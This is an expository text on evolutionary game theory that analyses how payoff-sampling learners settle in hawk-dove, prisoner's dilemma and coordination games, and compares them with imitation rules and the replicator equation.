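Let W(x) be the probability that the hawk average beats the dove average when the share of hawks is x. This is the same function as for the imitate-if-better rule, because both rules compare averages of k payoffs. The difference is in the resting point. Imitators stop changing where W(x) = 1/2, so that hawks and doves win equally many comparisons. Payoff samplers stop changing where

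W(x) = x.

With k = 1, hawk wins exactly when the hawk trial meets a dove, so W(x) = 1 − x and the population settles at x = 0.5. For larger samples and g = 0.8, W(x) has the same formulas as under the imitate-if-better rule. With k = 2, W(x) = x at x = 0.579, where the two terms of W are 0.178 and 0.401. With k = 3, W(x) = x at x = 0.620, where the three terms are 0.055, 0.269 and 0.296.

| Sample size k | Hawks under payoff sampling | Hawks under imitate-if-better | Hawk's expected payoff (payoff sampling) | Dove's expected payoff (payoff sampling) | Population average (payoff sampling) |
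|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The learners have the same information under both rules, but payoff samplers end up further from the equal-payoff point, x = 0.8. For hawks to stay at 80 percent of the population, hawk would have to win 80 percent of the tests. At x = 0.8 it wins only 20 percent with k = 1, 35 percent with k = 2 and 45 percent with k = 3. Even with a very large sample it would win only about half, because the two strategies earn the same on average there. Hawks can therefore be a majority only where they earn clearly more than doves, and the distance between where the samplers end up and 0.8 shrinks slowly as k grows.

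Payoff sampling approaches its resting point quickly, however. With k = 1 the equation is dx/dt = 1 − 2x, and the distance from the resting point halves every 0.35 units of time. Under the replicator equation, the distance halves every 4.3 units near the mixture.

Most changes in g also leave the resting point unchanged. With k = 1 it is 0.5 for every g. With k = 2 it is 0.38 if g is below 1/3, 0.42 if g is between 1/3 and 1/2, and 0.58 if g is above 1/2. Arigapudi and colleagues remark that in one population, sampling only moves the mixture. With separate populations of buyers and sellers, sampling can do much more.

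### What the test responds to

Payoff sampling is sensitive to some features of a game that don't affect the replicator equation, such as a bonus that depends only on the opponent. Suppose everyone who meets a hawk receives an extra 1.5, whatever they played. Hawks now earn 1.5 against a hawk and 1.8 against a dove, while doves earn 1.7 and 1. Hawk's advantage over dove is unchanged against either opponent, so the equal-payoff point is still 0.8. But a hawk trial that meets a hawk now beats a dove trial that meets a dove. With k = 1, hawk wins with probability 1 − x², and the share of hawks settles at 0.62, up from 0.50. The bonus affects the comparison because the two trials can meet different opponents; it would cancel if the learner tried both strategies on the same one.

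Osborne and Rubinstein show that listing a strategy several times also changes the outcome, because each entry gets its own trial. If learners treat hawk as two strategies, "firm" and "tough", and test each once, dove wins only when both trials meet hawks. The share of hawks then settles where 1 − x = x², which again gives 0.62. Ten names for hawk would raise it to about 83 percent. A second name would change nothing under the replicator equation.

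In the joint project, joining pays 10 if the partner joins and 0 otherwise, and working alone always pays 3. With one trial, joining wins exactly when the partner in that trial joins. Its chance of winning, W(x), therefore equals the share of joiners, x, and every population state is at rest. With two trials, meeting one joiner is enough, since an average of 5 beats 3. Joining then wins with probability 1 − (1 − x)², which is more than x at every mixed state, so the population ends with everyone joining even if it starts with very few joiners. The same happens with three trials. With four, meeting one joiner is no longer enough, and a few joiners can't grow into a majority. Everyone ends up joining only if the starting share of joiners is above 23 percent, compared with 30 percent under the replicator equation.

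### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Sampling can create a mixture of strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas in hawk-dove it shifts one that already exists. Let two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + G and the cooperator loses L. G is therefore the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and L is the loss from being the only one to cooperate. Both are positive, so defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Let q be the share of cooperators.

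With k = 1, cooperation wins the test only if the cooperation trial meets a cooperator (payoff 1) and the defection trial meets a defector (payoff 0). This has probability q(1 − q), so

dq/dt = q(1 − q) − q = −q².

Sethi showed that cooperation dies out from every starting point. The decline is slow, and a fall from 50 percent to 1 percent takes 98 units of time.

Now let k be 2 or more, and suppose that nearly everyone defects. A learner's k cooperation trials include one cooperator with probability of about kq. Cooperation then earns 1 once and −L in the other k − 1 trials, while defection has probably earned 0 throughout. Cooperation wins if

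1 − (k − 1)L > 0, that is, if L < 1/(k − 1).

If L is smaller than 1/(k − 1), about a share kq of learners choose cooperation while only a share q give it up, so cooperation spreads and universal defection is unstable. If L is larger than 1/(k − 1), learners choose cooperation only if they meet at least two cooperators while trying it. The probability of this is of order q², far less than q when q is small, so universal defection is stable. The gain G doesn't affect this result, because meeting a cooperator while trying defection only makes defection look better.

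We can find where the population settles when k = 2 and both G and L are below 1. Over two trials, cooperation earns 2, 1 − L or −2L in total, depending on whether it meets two cooperators, one or none. Defection earns 2 + 2G, 1 + G or 0. With G and L below 1, cooperation wins exactly when its trials meet more cooperators than the defection trials do. This happens with probability

2q(1 − q) · (1 − q)² + q² · (1 − q²).

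At rest it must equal q. Dividing both sides by q gives

1 = 2(1 − q)³ + q(1 − q²),

and the solution is q = 0.282. About 28 percent of the population cooperates, and since the probability is above q for every smaller positive share and below q for every larger one, the population gets there from any mixed start.

*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) proves a general version. For any k of 2 or more, if both G and L are below 1/(k − 1), the population goes from every mixed start to a single state with between 28 and 50 percent cooperators. The proof again compares numbers of cooperators. Cooperation wins only when its trials include more cooperators than defection's trials do. Each set of trials is equally likely to include more, and sometimes they tie, so cooperation wins less than half the time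 and its share stays below 50 percent. Ties become rarer as k grows, so the share of cooperators rises.

They also work out every case for two and three trials.

| Sample size k | Loss L | Gain G | Cooperators at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 0 |
| 2 | below 1 | below 1 | 28% |
| 2 | below 1 | above 1 | 25% |
| 2 | above 1 | any | 0 |
| 3 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | 33% |
| 3 | below 0.5 | above 0.5, with G + L below 1 | 32% |
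| 3 | below 0.5 | above 0.5, with G + L above 1 | 25% |
| 3 | above 0.5 | any | 0 |

With k = 2 and G = L = 0.5, a cooperator earns −0.08 on average and a defector 0.42. Under the imitate-if-better rule, cooperation would disappear, since Loginov proved that this rule eliminates any strategy that another pure strategy dominates. Under payoff sampling, defection wins 72 percent of tests, but cooperation wins the other 28 percent and keeps that share of the population. Learners who choose cooperation by mistake raise the population's average payoff to 0.28, compared with 0 if everyone defected.

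The result depends on learners trying cooperation and defection on different people without knowing the payoff table, since anyone who knew it would see that defection always pays more. Cooperation also depends on small samples. When G = L = 0.4, one trial of each strategy leads to universal defection, two trials to 28 percent cooperation and three to 33 percent. With four trials, L is above 1/(k − 1) = 1/3, so cooperation pays better only if its trials meet at least two more cooperators than the defection trials do. The population then returns to universal defection whatever its starting mix.

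### Dominated strategies that survive a single trial

In two-player games with two strategies, a strictly dominated strategy can't survive when k = 1. With three strategies it can, as Osborne and Rubinstein show with the following game. Two people each own two books, and each book is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person. Both decide how many of their own books to give away, with no promise of getting anything in return.

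| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give 0** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Give 1** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Give 2** | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Giving nothing is best against every opponent, and everyone giving nothing is a strict equilibrium. The only other S(1) equilibrium is a mixture in which 52 percent give nothing, 28 percent give one book and 20 percent give both. Sethi shows that the population moves away from everyone giving nothing and that the mixture is asymptotically stable. In a simulation that starts with 98 percent giving nothing, the population quickly reaches the mixture, where the average payoff is 3.36, compared with 2 when nobody gives.

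When a small share ε of the population gives something, giving spreads because learners have two separate chances to see it pay off. A learner trying "give 1" meets a giver with probability ε and then earns at least 4. In a separate trial of "give 2", the learner again meets a giver with probability ε and then earns at least 3. Either payoff beats the 2 that the learner almost certainly earned when trying to give nothing. About 2ε of the learners therefore become givers, while only ε stop giving. The prisoner's dilemma has only one kind of cooperation, so the inflow is slightly less than ε and defection wins.

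A third player has the same effect as a third strategy. In Sethi's three-person prisoner's dilemma, learners try each of the two strategies once, against two opponents each time. The population ends with 28 percent cooperators, as in the two-person game with k = 2. The results match because in both games learners choose cooperation when they meet more cooperators, out of two, while cooperating than while defecting.

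### Testing whether a strict equilibrium is stable

The same reasoning applies to all the examples. When a small share ε of the population departs from a strict equilibrium, nearly all learners meet only people who play the equilibrium strategy, and so choose it themselves. A few learners, with probability proportional to ε, meet exactly one deviant in all their trials. The probability of meeting two or more is of order ε², which is negligible by comparison. Stability therefore usually depends on how meeting one deviant changes a learner's total payoff from each strategy.

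Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, distinguish two ways in which a deviant can destabilise the equilibrium. Let s be the equilibrium strategy and u(i, j) the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. A deviant who plays j is a supporter of strategy i if one meeting with j is enough to lift i's total above that of s:

u(i, j) + (k − 1) u(i, s) > k · u(s, s).

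The deviant is a spoiler if it turns up in the trials of s and pulls down the total there until the second-best reply to s, call it t, comes out ahead:

u(s, j) + (k − 1) u(s, s) < k · u(t, s).

Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma and givers in the book game are supporters. A spoiler can gain nothing from the encounter but still make the equilibrium strategy look bad.

Under Sethi's earlier test for k = 1, a strict equilibrium of a two-player game is unstable if every other strategy supports at least two strategies, as both kinds of giver do in the book game. When k is 2 or more, supporting one is enough, because a learner has k chances to meet the deviant. A group of strategies can then invade if each member is supported by some member of the group, possibly itself.

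Arigapudi and colleagues turned this into a precise criterion for games without exact ties between totals. When k is at least 2, a strict equilibrium is stable if and only if every group of other strategies contains at least one that no member of the group helps, by supporting or by spoiling. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, show that it is enough to strike out harmless strategies one at a time. With 11 strategies, this takes at most 10 rounds, whereas a direct check would involve 1,024 groups. They also relax the condition about ties, which none of the more than 20 numerical examples in six papers on the subject meets.

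The book game shows how the elimination works. With k = 2, giving one book supports itself because it can earn 4 + 1 = 5, while giving nothing earns 2 + 2 = 4, so universal selfishness is unstable. With k = 4, giving nothing earns 8. Giving one book earns 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10 if one of the opponents gives both books, so giving two books supports giving one. But giving two books earns at most 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6 with one good meeting, which is less than 8, so no strategy supports it and it dies out. Without it, giving one book can earn at most 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, also less than 8, so it dies out too and universal selfishness is stable.

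Payoff sampling can also make some strict equilibria stable and others unstable. Suppose two people each choose 1, 2 or 3, and both earn the number they chose if their choices match and nothing otherwise. All three agreements are strict equilibria and therefore stable under the replicator equation. Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that when learners try each strategy k times, with k at least 2, an agreement is stable if k exceeds the highest possible payoff divided by the agreement's own payoff, and unstable if k is below that ratio. The agreements on 2 and 3 are therefore stable for every such k, while the agreement on 1 is unstable at k = 2 and stable from k = 4. At k = 3, one lucky match on 3 earns as much as three matches on 1, so the agreement on 1 is stable if learners keep their current strategy in a tie, but not if they choose at random.

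The better agreement has an advantage because one success with it outweighs several moderate successes. This advantage disappears if three or more people must all make the same choice to earn anything, because one deviant can't produce a success. Arigapudi and colleagues find that every agreement is then stable for every k.

With only two strategies, the payoffs from mismatches can determine which one the population adopts, even when k = 1. In one of Sethi's games, two people who both choose A earn 1 each, and two who both choose B earn 0 each. In a mismatch both players lose, but the B player loses more. A wins whenever its trial meets an A player, and also when both trials end in a mismatch, so the population moves to A from any starting mix of the two strategies. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* uses the same calculation, with k = 1, to follow the average beliefs of two players.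 It finds that, of the two outcomes in which both players choose the same pure strategy, one is always unstable and the other always stable.

In *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025), the eigenvalues at the unstable agreement are 1 and −3, so some small disturbances there grow. At the stable agreement both eigenvalues are −1, so small disturbances shrink.

### When a dominant strategy wins

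When learners try each strategy k times, with k at least 2, each strict equilibrium is unstable if k is below some threshold and stable otherwise. This result doesn't cover k = 1, and an equilibrium that is stable with one trial can be unstable with two. Sandholm and colleagues give an example with a spoiler.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
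| **C** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A is best against every opponent. Suppose nearly everyone plays A and a learner tries each strategy twice. If one of the two A trials meets a B player, A earns 6 + 1 = 7, while B, tested on two A players, earns 4 + 4 = 8, so the learner picks B. When a share ε of the population deviates from A, about 2ε of learners make this mistake. B therefore spreads, and the population settles with about 29 percent using the two dominated strategies. With one trial of each strategy, just under ε of learners make a mistake, and A takes over from every mixed start. With three trials, A earns 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 after meeting one B player, against B's 12, so a population in which everyone plays A is stable again.

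If k is large enough, a strictly dominant strategy takes over from every starting point. Sandholm and colleagues point out that this result still needs a proof, even though averages over many trials come close to expected payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma with G = L = 0.4 shows why.

By the law of large numbers, cooperation is unlikely to win when learners try each strategy many times. For any small threshold, such as 1 percent, a large enough number of trials k keeps the probability that cooperation wins below that threshold at every population state. The share of cooperators then falls to about 1 percent. For the share to keep falling to zero, the probability that cooperation wins must stay below the share itself, even when that share is one in a million, and a fixed bound of 1 percent does not guarantee this.

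The single-deviant argument covers very small shares of cooperators, but only up to a limit that may shrink as k grows. With four, five or six trials, cooperation wins only if its trials include at least two cooperators. If q is the share of cooperators, the probability of this is at most k(k − 1)/2 times q², which is less than q when q is below 1/6, 1/10 or 1/15, respectively. In principle, the region this argument covers could shrink faster than the region the law of large numbers leaves uncovered, and cooperation could then always persist from some states in between.

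Sandholm and colleagues close the gap by bounding the probability of very unrepresentative samples. When deviants are rare, a learner chooses the wrong strategy only if deviants make up more than some fixed fraction b of the sampled opponents. If their true share is at most b/3, the probability of such a sample falls exponentially with k, and it also shrinks faster than the share of deviants. For large k, this probability is therefore smaller than that share at every state near the equilibrium, so the dominant strategy's share rises to 100 percent.

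The proven result is weaker for a dominated strategy in a game without a dominant strategy. If learners test every strategy, the dominated strategy's share eventually falls below any given positive level when k is large enough for that level, but it need not reach zero.

Learners who test only some of the strategies can keep using even worse ones. In another example from Sandholm and colleagues, strategy 1 always pays 1, strategy 2 always pays 2, and strategy 3 pays 2 except against itself, when it pays 0. Nobody who tested all three would choose strategy 1. But if each learner tests only their current strategy and one other, once each, and breaks ties at random, strategy 3 ties with strategy 2 often enough to survive. A learner who compares strategies 1 and 3, and meets another user of strategy 3 while testing it, gets 1 and 0 and chooses strategy 1. About 5 percent of the population ends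 up using strategy 1.

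## Can small samples make a mixture stable where the replicator equation rules it out?

When buyers always meet sellers, the hawk-dove mixture is a saddle under the replicator equation, so a slight difference between the two sides grows. But with g = 0.8 and two trials of each strategy, payoff samplers move to a mixture from almost any start, and the two pure outcomes, in which one side plays hawk and the other dove, are unstable.

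Let x be the share of hawks among buyers and y the share among sellers. Buyers try each strategy k times on sellers, and sellers do the same on buyers. If W(y) is the probability that hawk wins a buyer's test when a share y of sellers are hawks, then

dx/dt = W(y) − x

dy/dt = W(x) − y.

W is the same function as in the one-population game. It falls from 1, when all opponents are doves, to 0, when all are hawks, so W(p) = p at exactly one point p, and x = y = p is a resting point of both versions of the game. With one population, play converges to this point from every start. With two, whether it does depends on how steep W is at p.

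### How steep the response may be

Write x = p + a and y = p + b for a state near the mixture, and let s be the size of W's slope at p. An extra seller hawk makes buyers less likely to choose hawk, so

da/dt = −s b − a

db/dt = −s a − b.

Adding the equations shows that a + b shrinks at rate 1 + s. Subtracting them shows that a − b, the difference between the populations, changes at rate s − 1. This difference shrinks at rate 1 as buyers and sellers revise and leave their old strategies, and grows at rate s as new choices respond to the other side's behaviour. The mixture is asymptotically stable if s is below 1 and a saddle if s is above 1.

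Under the replicator equation, no interior mixture attracts two populations. This rule doesn't carry over to the sampling dynamic, because the outflow term −x makes the buyers' rate of change depend on their own state.

The pure outcomes need a separate test. Suppose nearly all buyers are hawks and nearly all sellers are doves, with a small share a of dovish buyers and a small share b of hawkish sellers. Let s₀ and s₁ be the sizes of W's slope at 0 and at 1. Then

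da/dt = s₀ b − a

db/dt = s₁ a − b.

When more sellers play hawk, more buyers switch to dove at a rate set by s₀, and when more buyers play dove, more sellers switch to hawk at a rate set by s₁. Deviations from the mixture therefore grow if s₀ × s₁ exceeds 1 and die out if it is below 1.

### One, two and three trials

With k = 1, W(y) = 1 − y for every g, and both equations become

dx/dt = dy/dt = 1 − x − y.

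Every state with x + y = 1 is at rest, and the difference x − y never changes. Two populations that start with 52 and 50 percent hawks end with 51 and 49 percent. Under the replicator equation, the buyers would all become hawks. The pure outcomes are the two ends of this line of resting points. If the populations are pushed off one of them, they stop at a nearby point on the line.

With k = 2 and g = 0.8, the mixture lies at x = y = 0.58 and the slope there is 0.69. The difference between buyers and sellers shrinks at a rate of 0.31, so it halves about every 2.2 units of time.

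Near the outcome with hawkish buyers and dovish sellers, a seller who meets one dovish buyer in two hawk trials earns 1.8 in total. Two dove trials against hawks earn 0.4, so the seller becomes a hawk. A buyer who meets one hawkish seller in two hawk trials also earns 1.8, but two dove trials against doves earn 2, so the buyer becomes a dove. With two trials, the chance of meeting a rare opponent is about twice that opponent's share. The share of sellers who choose hawk after sampling therefore rises with the share of dovish buyers at a slope of 2, and the share of buyers who choose dove rises with the share of hawkish sellers at the same slope. The product of the slopes is 4, and small deviations grow at rate 1 per unit of time. The mixture is the only interior resting point, so the populations converge to it from every start except the two pure outcomes.

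The mixture makes sellers better off and buyers much worse off than the pure outcome does. At the pure outcome, buyers earn 1.8 and sellers 0.2, an average of 1. At the mixture, both earn 0.67 on average, because two hawks meet in about a third of encounters and get nothing.

With k = 3, the mixture lies at 0.62 and its slope is 0.62, so it is still stable. The pure outcomes are now stable too. A buyer who meets one hawkish seller in three hawk trials earns 3.6 in total, more than the 3 from three dove trials, and stays a hawk. Only sellers still react to a single rare opponent. Since s₀ is 0, the product is 0, and deviations by buyers and sellers no longer reinforce each other.

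A saddle lies between each pure outcome and the mixture, one with 95 percent hawks among buyers and 14 percent among sellers, and the other with the roles reversed. If 90 percent of buyers and 20 percent of sellers start as hawks, both populations move to 62 percent hawks. If the starting shares are 97 and 10 percent, all buyers end up as hawks and all sellers as doves. So even when sampling makes the mixture stable, the outcome a particular market reaches depends on its history. For g = 0.8, this is true at every common sample size from three upwards at which the mixture is stable.

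The result also depends on g. With k = 2 and g below 1/3, playing hawk against one dove and one hawk earns less than playing dove against two hawks, so hawk wins only if both its trials are against doves. The mixture then lies at 0.38, the slope there is 1.24, and the populations go to a pure outcome, as under the replicator equation.

### Why large samples bring the saddle back

W must fall from 1 to 0 as the share of hawks among opponents rises from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1 in size for every k. But k affects where the fall takes place. When samples are large, hawk wins almost every test if less than 80 percent of opponents are hawks, and almost none if more than 80 percent are. W then drops steeply near 0.8, and the mixture lies on this steep part.

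The difference between the two averages has mean g − x and a standard deviation proportional to 1/√k. The probability of choosing hawk therefore drops over a range of x that narrows in the same proportion, and the steepness of the drop grows roughly with √k. With k = 100 and g = 0.8, the steepness at the mixture is about 3.5. If the share of hawks among sellers falls by one percentage point, the share of revising buyers who choose hawk rises by about 3.5 points, and the difference between the two populations' hawk shares doubles in about 0.3 units of time.

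For samples of intermediate size, the slope does not rise smoothly with k, because changing k by one changes which combinations of encounters let hawk win. At exactly g = 0.8, some combinations produce ties. Breaking ties in favour of dove gives the same result as a g slightly below 0.8, and breaking them in favour of hawk gives the same result as a g slightly above it. The table shows the size of the slope at the mixture under both tie-breaking rules.

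| Sample size k | g just below 0.8 | g just above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.04 |

The mixture is robustly stable with up to four trials. With five to nine, its stability can depend on tiny changes in the payoffs or on how learners break ties. With ten or more, the mixture is a saddle again and only pure outcomes are attractors. Larger samples therefore bring the share of hawks closer to the equal-payoff point in the one-population game, but make the mixture unstable in the two-population game.

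### How general the result is

Arigapudi and colleagues prove the main theorems in the working paper that supplied this version of the hawk-dove game. They let the hawk's gain g and the dove's loss l differ, and show that the populations always converge to some resting point. If the deviations near the pure outcomes reinforce each other, that resting point must be mixed.

The paper also finds that when all learners have the same sample size and g and l are large, the symmetric mixture is asymptotically stable for every k from 2 to 19 and unstable at k = 20. At these payoffs, hawk wins the test exactly when the hawk trials meet more than half as many doves as the dove trials do. The mixture rises from 0.58 at k = 2 to 0.80 at k = 19, while the slope falls to 0.62 at k = 3 and then rises to 0.99.

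The theorem is stated for g and l above 1/k, but when g = l, the counting rule in its proof requires a larger g. Suppose each strategy meets one dove in its k trials. Under the rule, hawk should win. Hawk's total is 1 + g and dove's is 1 + (k − 1)(1 − g), so hawk wins only if g is above 1 − 1/k. For k = 5 this means above 0.8, and in the table the slope jumps from 0.69 to 1.27 as g drops past that value. For k = 19 it means above 0.947. So the threshold of 20 applies to games in which a hawk takes nearly everything from a dove, and the limit is lower in milder games.

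In the published successor, *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics*, Arigapudi and Heller (2025) conclude that revising on the basis of a few trials often leads two populations to an interior state. They give examples with g = 0.4 and g = 0.85. When g = 0.4, the mixture at 0.42 attracts almost every start with two trials, but with five trials its slope is 1.07 and it is no longer stable. When g = 0.85, the mixture is the only stable outcome with two trials, and both it and the pure outcomes are stable with three to six. With seven trials, the mixture's slope is 1.28 and only the pure outcomes are stable.

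Arigapudi and colleagues computed the dynamics for ten values of g between 0.05 and 0.95 and 36 distributions of sample sizes, some with one size for everybody and some with a mix. Under payoff sampling, about half of the combinations lead to the pure outcomes. About 40 percent, many of them with large g, lead to the symmetric mixture from all or almost all starting points. In the remaining tenth, either the populations reach a mixed state in which one is more hawkish than the other, or the pure outcomes and the mixture both attract a sizeable share of starting points. They also simulated ten of the combinations 100 times each with 1,000 agents, with qualitatively the same outcomes.

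Those percentages describe the grid, which includes many populations with very small samples. They are not an estimate of how often real markets would end up in a mixture.

### When learners differ in how much they try

The test for the pure outcomes extends easily to a market where some people try each strategy once and others try it many times. When nearly all buyers are hawkish and nearly all sellers are dovish, a learner who tries each strategy k times meets a rare opponent with a probability of about k times that opponent's share, but changes strategy only if k is small enough for one such meeting to matter. With g = 0.8, one hawkish seller can turn a buyer into a dove only if the buyer's k is 1 or 2, while one dovish buyer can turn a seller into a hawk for every k up to 8.

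The slope s₀ is the average of k over all learners, counting everyone with more than two trials as zero. The other slope, s₁, is the same average, but counts only those with more than eight trials as zero. Suppose 20 percent of learners on each side try each strategy twice and 80 percent try it eight times. Then s₀ is 0.4, s₁ is 6.8, and their product is 2.72, so both pure outcomes are unstable. If everyone tried each strategy eight times, s₀ would be 0 and both would be stable. A minority of buyers who try each strategy only twice is enough to make the convention unstable, because sellers who try each strategy eight times detect the rare dovish buyer and react strongly.

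The pure outcomes are unstable only if the cautious group's samples are also fairly small. If the 80 percent tried each strategy 20 times, a single dovish buyer in the sample would no longer change a seller's choice. Both slopes would be 0.4, and the pure outcomes would be stable again.

### Learners who watch actions instead of payoffs

These results depend on what people sample as well as on how small the samples are. Under action sampling, a reviser observes what k opponents did and chooses the best reply to that sample, which requires knowing the payoff table. In the hawk-dove game, the best reply is hawk if the share of hawks in the sample is below g, and dove otherwise.

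With g = 0.8 and k = 2, a reviser plays dove only after seeing two hawks, so W(x) = 1 − x². With three or four observations, the reviser also plays dove only if all of them are hawks. The table compares the two kinds of sample.

| Sample size k | Mixture, payoff sampling | Slope | Mixture, action sampling | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
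| 4 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.52 |

Action samplers are on the unstable side of 1 each time, and their populations end in a pure outcome. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that this always happens when everybody observes the same number of opponents k, with k ≥ 2. The only interior resting point is then unstable. With k = 1, a reviser plays the opposite of the one action observed, and the resting points again form the line x + y = 1.

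This follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a certain number of hawks among k random opponents. An action sampler plays hawk when the sample contains at most m hawks, where m is the largest number for which hawk is still the best reply. The size of W's slope at x is k times the probability of seeing exactly m hawks among k − 1 opponents. As x goes from 0 to 1, this probability rises to a single peak at x = m/(k − 1) and then falls. The slope's average size over this range is 1, so its size near the peak is above 1. The proof shows that the resting point is always close enough to the peak for the slope's size there to exceed 1.

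A payoff sampler's choice depends on two independent samples, one for each strategy, so the slope can have two peaks with a valley between them. With k = 2 and g = 0.8, the slope is 2 at x = 0, falls to 0.36 at x = 0.37, and climbs back to 2 at x = 1. Its average is still 1, but the mixture at 0.58 lies in the valley. The pure outcomes are unstable and the mixture is stable because payoff samplers react strongly to rare opponents and weakly to small changes in a mixed population.

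Adding randomness to the choice itself doesn't necessarily help. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) studies learners who usually, but not always, choose the better reply to a sample of observed actions. The mixed equilibrium of a two-strategy coordination game remains unstable under this rule. The hawk-dove game between two populations is a coordination game of this kind, since each side wants to play the opposite of the other.

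### A mix of small and large action samples

The single peak disappears when learners observe different numbers of opponents. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) shows that action samplers can then sustain a stable mixture too.

The simplest case has two groups in each population. A share α of learners observe two opponents, and the rest know the exact share of hawks on the other side. With g = 0.8, the informed learners all play hawk as long as that share is below 0.8. The others play hawk unless they see two hawks. Together they give

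W(x) = (1 − α) + α(1 − x²) = 1 − αx².

With α = 0.5, the mixture lies at x = 0.73 and the slope there is 0.73, so it is stable. Small changes in x affect only the small samplers, who are half of the population, because the informed learners keep playing hawk. The mixture is stable for any α between about 0.31 and 0.75. Below that range, hawks reach 80 percent, where all the informed learners respond to the slightest change in x and the mixture becomes a saddle. Above it, the small samplers respond too strongly for the mixture to be stable.

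Large samples contribute to the slope mainly in a narrow peak at 0.8, while small samples contribute over the whole range. The mixture at 0.73 lies below this peak, where only the small samples contribute.

The pure outcomes remain stable in this example, and the mixture attracts only nearby starts. A saddle lies where 80 percent of buyers and 63 percent of sellers are hawks. If 85 percent of buyers and 60 percent of sellers start as hawks, informed sellers see too many hawkish buyers and switch to dove, buyers see fewer hawkish sellers, and the market ends with hawkish buyers and dovish sellers. In other cases the mixture's basin of attraction is large. Arigapudi and colleagues calculate that when g = 0.95 and 30 percent of learners observe two opponents while 70 percent observe 50, the symmetric mixture attracts about 88 percent of all possible starts.

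Arigapudi and colleagues (2025) prove that games in which the two sides want very different outcomes have stable states where the sides fail to coordinate in more than half of all encounters. Starting from any distribution of sample sizes, greatly increasing the samples of half the learners on each side is enough to produce such a state. One of their examples corresponds to a hawk-dove game with g of about 0.95, where half of the learners observe three opponents and half observe 1,000. Both populations settle at 77 percent hawks, and 65 percent of encounters are between two hawks or two doves.

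A mixture that attracts almost all starting points is rarer under action sampling. Some learners must observe only one opponent, and others must observe more, but few enough that a single unexpected observation can change their choice. When g = 5/6 and half the learners observe one opponent while half observe five, both populations go to 63 percent hawks. Moderately larger samples can even destabilize the pure outcomes. If g = 0.25 and 75 percent of learners observe one opponent while 25 percent observe two, the product of the slopes is 15/16 and the pure outcomes are stable. If the second group observes three opponents instead, the product is 9/8 and both pure outcomes are unstable.

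Action sampling leads to the pure outcomes in 90 percent of the grid's 360 combinations, compared with about half for payoff sampling. Every combination that produces a symmetric mixture under action sampling also produces one under payoff sampling.

The effect also occurs outside the hawk-dove game. In the joint project, joining pays 10 if the partner joins and 0 otherwise, while working alone pays 3. Suppose 55 percent of a single population observe two people and join if at least one of them did, while the other 45 percent know the true share of joiners and join only if it is above 30 percent. Starting from a few joiners, the share rises to 18 percent and stays there, even though joiners then earn 1.8 on average and loners earn 3. If the share starts above 30 percent, the informed learners join too, and eventually everyone joins.

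In such states, people with small samples could earn more by collecting more information, but the gain may be slight. In the hawk-dove example with α = 0.5, hawks earn 0.48 on average and doves 0.41. Just over half of the small samplers play dove, so relying on a small sample lowers their average payoff by about 0.04. The 2025 paper adds that new people keep entering markets such as housing, where first-time buyers meet experienced investors, and that people tend to trust small samples more than they should. If neither were true and information were easy to get, the group of small samplers would shrink, and with g = 0.8 the mixture would disappear once fewer than about 31 percent of learners relied on two observations.

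## How many payoffs must learners see before expected payoffs balance?

In the one-population hawk-dove game with g = 0.8, the number of payoffs needed depends heavily on the learning rule. Proportional imitators balance the expected payoffs of hawk and dove even if each person has seen only one payoff. People who copy whoever earned more come within one percentage point of 80 percent hawks, the share at which expected payoffs balance, once they average about 30 payoffs on each side of the comparison. Payoff samplers need about 4,200 payoffs per strategy to come that close.

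| Sample size k | Payoff sampling | Imitate-if-better | Proportional imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.799 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each entry is the share of hawks at the rest point. The values for finite k are calculated from the payoff table, with ties split evenly. The limit for payoff sampling follows from a theorem by Osborne and Rubinstein, and Schlag's result implies that proportional imitation is exact.

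### Payoff sampling: a gap of order 1/√k

A hawk trial pays 0 or 1 + g, and a dove trial pays 1 − g or 1. A payoff with two possible values that differ by c has variance c²x(1 − x) when the opponent is a hawk with probability x. The two sets of trials use different opponents, so their variances add. The hawk average minus the dove average therefore has mean g − x and standard deviation s(x)/√k, where

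s(x)² = ((1 + g)² + g²) x(1 − x).

For large k the difference is approximately normal. Let z(x) be the normal quantile of x, the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share x of a bell curve lies. Hawk wins the test with probability x when its expected lead equals z(x) standard deviations, so the population is at rest where

g − x = s(x) z(x) / √k.

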